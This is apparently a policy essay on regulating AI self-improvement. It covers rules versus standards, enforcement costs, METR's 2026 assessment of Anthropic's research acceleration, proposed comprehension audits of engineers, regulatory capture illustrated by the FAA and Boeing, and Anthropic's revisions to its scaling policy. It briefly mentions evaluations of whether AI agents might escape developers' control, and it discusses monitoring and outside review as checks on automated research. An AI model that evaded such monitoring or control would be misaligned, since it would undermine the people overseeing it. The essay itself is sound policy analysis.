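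A single large company can escape a standard by building its systems in a way that makes compliance expensive later. Suppose it could isolate its systems for $4 million while building them, but doesn't, and adding isolation afterwards would cost $12 million. A regulator that weighs costs against benefits would then excuse the company, although it should have required isolation from the start. A rule prevents this, provided the company believes the regulator will enforce it.

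Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so it is closer to the case of a single company than to that of many companies. OpenAI's researchers already say they would rather lose a large share of their computing power than their coding agents. A company that has reorganised its research around agents can truthfully tell a regulator that changing back would be ruinous, so a company that expects a vague law has a reason to reorganise quickly. This is a reason to write at least some rules early.

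The model assumes that the regulator knows what the precaution is worth and that everyone obeys a rule, so it leaves out two problems that matter for AI. Standards also do better in the model when the regulator is very unsure about costs, as is the case with new safeguards. So the argument is strongest for precautions that are cheap for companies to build in now but would be very expensive to add later.

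### Speeding drivers and nursing homes

Under Kaplow's theory, a rule suits conduct like driving, which millions of people do daily in much the same way. In December 1995, when the federal government stopped requiring numerical speed limits, Montana went back to a standard, its "reasonable and prudent" law for daytime driving. A few months later, a patrol officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour on a two-lane highway. The officer considered this too fast for the road but gave no opinion on what speed would have been lawful. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court ruled that the law was too vague to punish him under. In 1999 the legislature set a daytime limit of 75 miles per hour on interstate highways, so after several years of disputes the state had to write a rule anyway.

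*The Politics of Legalism* (1995), by John and Valerie Braithwaite, compared nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia. American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules to apply, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, which covered such things as residents' privacy and dignity. The Braithwaites found that the Australians reached more consistent results. No inspector could check 500 rules on one visit, so each American tended to look for the violations she knew or cared about. The Australians could consider all 31 standards and discuss the evidence with staff and residents.

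Kaplow expects rules to save effort on each act, but that depends on the rule being easy to apply. A speed limit is, but a rulebook with hundreds of entries may not be. The officials' circumstances also differed. The Montana officer made a quick decision at the roadside that could lead to a conviction, while the Australian inspectors worked in teams and could ask a nursing home to improve.

An AI regulator would work more like the Australian nursing-home inspectors, since it would visit a few companies repeatedly. But those inspectors could see whether residents were clean and well treated, while nobody can tell from an office visit whether a future system will stay under control. The Braithwaites' finding therefore supports broad duties about things an inspector can observe today, such as who can switch off the monitoring, much more than it supports duties that depend on predicting what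 a successor will do.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence of what an inspector could see comes from METR, the non-profit evaluator that assessed Anthropic's rate of progress in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took METR eleven weeks, from August to late October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

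This took about half a year of one person's time. With 15 people, a government could keep a team of that size inside each of six frontier companies all year. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost $7.5 million, much less than the drafting cost in the earlier example. So money for inspectors is unlikely to be the main obstacle, although people with the right skills may be hard to find.

METR mainly measured Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate was about two, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

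Anthropic's own policy has a threshold at almost exactly this point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Although this sounds like a crisp rule, people who studied the evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had met it:

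- In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.
- METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
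- Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published results that Anthropic had crossed it.

A numerical threshold lowers enforcement costs only if somebody can measure the number cheaply and reliably. An inspector can count computing operations, but whether progress has doubled depends on the choice of tests, the starting date and an estimate of how much of the change is due to AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's ban on systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research would raise the same questions in cases where defendants could go to prison.

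METR also had to publish its conclusion without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Its agreement with Anthropic let the company remove anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed this evidence in order not to help other developers. The removed evidence includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving and details of what might slow that improvement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and describe in general terms what was missing.

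Outsiders therefore have to trust METR, and some already rely on it heavily. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the published estimate in bringing forward its forecast of fully automated AI research to 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the rest. A regulator with legal powers could look without the company's permission, but to punish the company it would have to put the evidence before a court, perhaps in a closed hearing.

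Companies may be more secretive about self-improvement than about other risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. It states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A competitor could probably learn little about building better models from evidence about escapes, but may learn a great deal from evidence about faster research.

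An evaluator invited by a developer cannot compel it to answer. Halfway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. A government that set a quota on the computing developers could use for research by AI agents would need to make the same check.

Reading what companies publish costs much less than sending people in to inspect them, but METR's work suggests that it is a poor substitute. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests and a staff survey. Anthropic's next report, from August, was 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But an official who read only the public version would not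 have learned that Anthropic thought it plausible its research had already doubled in speed.

### Asking engineers to explain their work

Laws that require human approval need a further check, because a signature does not show that the person who signed understood the work. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and proposes testing the people who approve it instead of the code.

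In a comprehension audit, independent auditors who work inside the company choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and study it. They then call in the people responsible, at short notice, for an oral exam like a doctoral thesis defense, which might last 90 minutes. As a group, the staff must explain the design, how the software behaves, why they made their decisions and what they found. They may use AI to find and display documents, but not to answer questions. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

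If the staff fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the staff show they understand it. After repeated failures, the team responsible loses its right to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected systems and add safeguards. Staff can appeal, and the company may not discipline anyone for a poor answer.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. Fewer comments could partly reflect better code, and frontier companies may work differently, so the evidence suggests but doesn't prove that people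 understand less.

The company would not need many audits. If a share q of all research would fail an audit, and auditors choose n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)^n. A 99% chance of finding one each quarter would require 17 audits if the failure rate were 25%, and 90 if it were 5%. If each audit took two experts two weeks, including preparation, which is a guess, 17 audits would keep about five people busy.

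The proposed test is a standard, because auditors decide afterwards whether understanding was adequate, but a scoring guide and earlier decisions would gradually make it more predictable. No company has yet run a pilot, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that the scoring needs work and that secret projects could escape the audits. People can also fully understand a successor and still be wrong to build it. The audits help establish whether human approval is real, but someone else would have to judge whether the project is safe.

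### What a ban still has to check

A ban can seem cheap to enforce because there are no safeguards to assess. But somebody has to make sure that developers obey it, and most of the checks are the same as under graduated limits:

| What officials need to find out | Flat ban | Ban with an approval route | Graduated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is carrying out large training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
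| What AI agents contributed to a run | Yes, unless the ban depends only on computing | Yes, with the same exception | Yes |
| Whether a model has a forbidden or regulated capability | Yes, if the ban is on capabilities | Yes, if the ban is on capabilities | Yes |
| Whether people understood what they approved | Yes, if the ban allows work that humans approve | Yes, if approval depends on human oversight | Yes, if human oversight is a condition |
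| Whether the safeguards are adequate | No | Yes, for each applicant | Yes, for each regulated developer |

The ban therefore removes the need for the last check, which is probably the hardest and needs the most expert time. As the comparison of error costs showed, this is an advantage if reviewers often miss dangerous projects. A ban based on computing alone would be the cheapest to enforce, because inspectors could watch large data centres and ignore how people and agents had divided the work. A ban on automated research would require them to examine companies' internal records, much as METR did.

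Sampling also works less well for a ban. Seventeen audits are enough to discover that a company's staff have generally lost track of their work, but a ban can fail because of a single hidden project. If one project in 1,000 broke the law, auditors choosing at random would need to examine about 4,600 for a 99% chance of finding one. Inspectors would therefore need leads, such as unexplained use of computing or reports from employees. Bodkin and colleagues think frontier research would be difficult to hide within a company, because companies already track what uses the computing it needs. Small experiments, in which agents could discover more efficient training methods, would be harder to find.

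Governments can reduce the cost by making developers report on themselves. Kaplow notes that this tends to be efficient when the regulated company can get the information much more cheaply than the government, as a developer can with its own training runs. But more detailed categories give companies a reason to study how to describe their conduct instead of how to improve it. If the law treated research "led" by agents differently from research "assisted" by them, developers would pay lawyers to argue that their agents had only assisted.

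Severe penalties could make inspection harder. METR learned much of what it knows from employees who agreed to talk, and comprehension audits depend on staff admitting what they do not understand. An engineer who could face up to 20 years in prison under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have good reason to say nothing, and the US Constitution would protect her right not to incriminate herself. The company would still have to hand over its records, but inspectors would lose the people best able to explain them. Congress could protect employees from prosecution based on what they tell auditors, while keeping prison terms for those who hide a training run or falsify its records.

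## Who holds discretion, and the risk of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials come to serve the companies they supervise. A captured agency could approve dangerous projects even if it had plenty of inspectors and company employees were willing to talk to them. A standard leaves officials more to decide than a rule does, so companies seem to have more to gain by influencing them.

### How an industry wins over its regulator

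Most scholars trace the idea of regulatory capture to a 1971 article by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article does not use the phrase. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He rejected the belief that governments regulate only to correct market failures.

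His explanation, as ProMarket (2021) summarises it, is that producers can organise more easily than consumers. Lobbying costs money, and everyone on the winning side benefits whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a regulation costs 100 million consumers $10 each and earns five companies $200 million each. The total loss equals the total gain, but no consumer would spend an evening fighting the regulation, while each company could hire a team of lobbyists. Losing control of AI would harm people far more than losing $10. But one person's letter to Congress would still change very little, so a handful of frontier developers would probably keep much of this advantage.

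In Stigler's account, companies win because they are organised. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, added that they win because of what Congress doesn't know. In their model, Congress relies on an agency to find out how cheaply a company can do its work. If the agency finds evidence that the company is efficient, Congress can pay it less. The agency cannot forge such evidence, but it can pretend to have found none, and the company has a reason to reward it for doing so. An interest group therefore has more power when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant. The best defence is to reduce how much the company gains when the agency hides evidence.

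Their model is about regulating prices, but it has an awkward implication for a ban on AI self-improvement. Suppose an agency discovers that agents designed most of a new model. Under a ban, reporting this might cost the developer a $2 billion project. Under graduated limits, it might only move the project up a tier and add $50 million in safeguards. The developer would have forty times as much reason to want the evidence buried under the ban. (The figures are invented, and a top tier that nobody could satisfy would create the same incentive as a ban.)

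Officials can also favour an industry without anyone paying them. A regulator who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, and this requires no agreement that a whistleblower could expose, as bribery does. Industry can also influence officials through expertise. ProMarket describes "epistemological" capture, in which governments choose biased experts to design regulations. The legal scholar James Kwak has written about "cultural" capture, in which officials adopt an industry's views because they admire its people or spend time with them. AI regulators would be vulnerable through both careers and expertise, because many of the people who understand frontier training have worked for a frontier developer or would like to.

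### Influencing a rule before it exists

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes. In 1975 Donald Baker of the US Justice Department told the Senate that he thought the board protected the airlines, and that "the fault lies with the discretion the agency has and the use of it" (quoted in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014).

If Baker was right, lawmakers can limit capture by giving an agency less to decide. Rules also make favours easier to see. If the law forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and an agency allows a run of 10^25, any reporter who learns the size of the run can tell that something is wrong. A corrupt finding that a company met a standard such as "adequate safeguards" is hard to tell from an honest one. Rules expose favours only if outsiders can learn the size of the run, and an agency could also favour a company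 by never inspecting it.

Companies can get around the protection a fixed rule offers by influencing the rule before it passes, so that no official has to bend it for them later. One of Stigler's examples was a numerical limit, the maximum weight that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight. Stigler found higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks competed less. Limits were also higher where the roads were better, as they would be if lawmakers cared about damage to roads.

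An AI developer could similarly ask for a computing threshold just above its own largest training run, or for a broad exemption for safety research. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI safety bill, and the bill's sponsor accepted several of them. The amended bill, which the governor later vetoed, no longer created a new agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred.

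A strict rule can also help the companies it restricts. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large firms can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make American banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. If AI companies had to pay for permanent inspectors, a frontier developer would hardly notice the cost, while a start-up might give up.

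### What counts as proof

These mechanisms are plausible enough that people see capture almost everywhere. Another article in ProMarket, which admires Stigler's work, says that he overclaimed. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars often infer capture merely from the fact that an industry gained. They define it as the repeated or consistent direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by the intent and action of the industry itself. To show that it has happened, someone must do three things:

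- give an account of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Some famous evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was only predicting capture. They also question the economist W. Kip Viscusi's claim about limits on cotton dust in American factories. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied, and Viscusi presumed they liked how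 the cost kept out newcomers. But the limits might have survived because changing any American regulation is difficult, or because the public supported them.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their test may miss real cases of capture. They also separate weak capture, where an industry makes regulation worse but the public is still better off with it, from strong capture, where the public would do better to scrap or replace it. They suspect that weak capture is common, so evidence that companies had influenced an AI agency would not show that the country should replace the agency with a flat ban or no regulation at all.

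The SB 1047 amendments meet part of the test, since Anthropic asked for changes and got them, but people disagree about whether the changes made the bill worse for the public. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that a statute's purpose can serve as a proxy for the public interest. That would not help with a bill that lawmakers were still writing, but it is a good reason for any AI law to state its purpose clearly. If a statute's stated purpose were to ensure that people can stop any successor system, critics could check an agency's later decisions against it.

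### Inspectors who hoped for jobs

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) looked for capture among Australian nursing home inspectors, who later compared well with their American counterparts. It found three separate attitudes that people might call capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes faced in meeting the standards, and not being tough.

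Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. But former jobs didn't predict the other two attitudes, which were more common among inspectors who hoped to work in the industry later.

An inspector's attitudes and career did little to explain how toughly she enforced the standards. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on an official's situation and isn't a fixed trait she brings from an earlier employer. They thought it was a mistake to restrict movement between the industry and the agency. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave, so an agency could grow softer over the years even if no inspector changed her views.

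This gives an AI agency some reason to hire people from frontier developers despite the risk, since it would struggle to find the expertise elsewhere. The comparison with inspectors has limits, because an AI engineer's next job could pay far more than an inspector's. Evidence about such careers has long been scarce. Chicago Booth notes that critics of the revolving door have relied largely on anecdotes, although researchers have begun to collect better data.

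### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades allowed employees of aircraft manufacturers to do some of its safety checks. These employees used to report directly to the FAA, but a programme the FAA introduced in 2005 lets manufacturers manage them. Boeing did so while developing the 737 MAX.

Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor had given a false reading. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

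In an investigation published in 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had known about safety concerns and not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including on protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

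Boeing also had money at stake. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the new model. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A jury later acquitted the one whom prosecutors charged.)

The case satisfies Carpenter and Moss's test better than most. Few people would dispute that the public wanted safe aircraft, and when the FAA overruled specialists, it moved towards Boeing's position because Boeing pressed it to. The handling of MCAS is less clear evidence of capture, because an agency that a company deceives has not necessarily taken the company's side. But delegation made the deception easier, since the FAA had left much of the checking to people whose managers worked for Boeing.

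The FAA delegated this work partly because it lacked the staff and expertise to do it all itself. An AI agency would face the same shortage, and might well accept a developer's own tests of a successor. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's system by requiring the agency to approve each company employee who acts for it and prohibiting supervisors from interfering with those employees.

### Anthropic revises its own policy

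Boeing's employees at least acted for a public agency that could overrule them. AI developers decide for themselves whether to let agents work on a successor system. Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it makes that decision.

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped this commitment.

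Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main reason against pausing alone. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this hasn't happened yet but calls it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

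The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. The post also acknowledges that people had understood the old policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless. They have a point, because a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. Anthropic may still be right about the effects of stopping alone, but if so, voluntary limits cannot hold a company to a pause while its competitors continue. According to the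 policy itself, third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two narrower cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In both cases, Anthropic decides whether the evidence is good enough.

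Within Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October share-sale filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also concludes from the filing that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, so the people applying the threshold have a large commercial interest in the result.

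They can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that steady or slowing AI progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which steady progress might not be, and admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". This may well be an honest correction, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or avoiding one it was about to cross. That difficulty is the usual argument for having someone else set the limit.

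### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

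Acting on expectations is the more cautious approach. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. A company that waited for proof could be a generation late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. Forecasts were also among the evidence that METR could not publish.

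The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. In the filing, the company says it is "evaluating the implications". Its policy lists what it plans to do at this threshold: ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development that AI systems search for problems, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards, and reports on all this with outside review. Anthropic had already declared a goal similar to the one on defeating safeguards complete. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set a target in February for attacking its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, compared its results with those of outside testers, and decided in October that it had succeeded.

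The requirement for outside review also leaves some room for interpretation. It is strictest when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has said that its overall progress meets the threshold but has not named a model that does, so it is unclear whether the strictest requirement already applies. The policy leaves such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

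Anthropic then went further than its policy required. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that the threshold caused the pause. Pausing general release also doesn't by itself prevent a company from using a new model in its own research.

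Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay that also outlined possible legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for frontier AI in general. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company and, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, promises them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

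These steps weaken the argument that a company judging itself will always choose what is convenient. But Anthropic adopted them voluntarily and could reverse them next month without breaking any law limiting AI self-improvement.

### Self-regulation and capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of public regulation, so the term does not apply when a company weakens its own policy and no regulator is involved. Calling Anthropic's revision "capture" would also suggest the wrong remedy, because there is not yet an independent agency to free from industry influence.

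The problems of discretion and capture can become connected when laws borrow from companies' own safety policies. GovAI notes that these policies have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, a developer may revise the framework it has to follow if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so it can change part of what the law requires of it without lobbying anyone.

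There is much less evidence about the capture of public AI agencies. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research. The interviews show where to look for capture, but expert opinion cannot show that a company pushed a particular policy away from the public interest. Most AI agencies are also too new to have made many decisions to study.

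### Who would decide under each law

A flat ban, an approval route and graduated limits all require judgement, but they give it to different people:

| Decision | Flat ban | Ban with an approval route | Graduated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to draw the line | Legislature | Legislature, for the ban itself | Legislature, agency or the companies themselves |
| Whether a project crosses it | Company first, then prosecutors and courts | Company first, then the agency | Company first, then auditors or the agency |
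| Whether the safeguards are adequate | Nobody | Agency, using the company's evidence | Company first, then auditors or the agency |
| When to change the line | Legislature | Legislature, or the agency if the law lets it | Agency, or the companies if they write their own thresholds |
| Where companies would probably apply pressure | Definitions and exemptions | Individual approvals | Assessments, thresholds and the choice of auditor |

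Under a flat ban with a numerical limit, companies would have to do most of their lobbying before the law passed, when journalists and rival groups were watching. They would have few chances to weaken the limit afterwards, but lawmakers would also have few chances to correct it if companies had influenced it. If the ban were vague, prosecutors could decide not to bring a case and would not have to publish a reason.

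An approval route gives one agency a great deal of power, which makes that agency an obvious target for capture but also easier to hold responsible. Lawmakers could require it to publish each approval, name the official who signed it and record any objections from its specialists. The FAA's managers might have hesitated to overrule their engineers on the rudder cables if they had known the public would read about it that week.

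Graduated limits spread discretion more widely, and the company usually makes the first decision. Much then depends on who chooses and pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. In the experiment, some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

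Anthropic selects its own outside reviewers, although the trust must approve them and they may not have a financial interest in the company. If the agency under Khanna's bill assigned and paid the auditors inside each laboratory, the arrangement would resemble the one that worked in Gujarat. But rechecking the auditors' work would expose less favouritism than it does in factories, because a second inspector can repeat a measurement of chimney smoke, while two honest auditors could disagree about the same safety case for a successor system.
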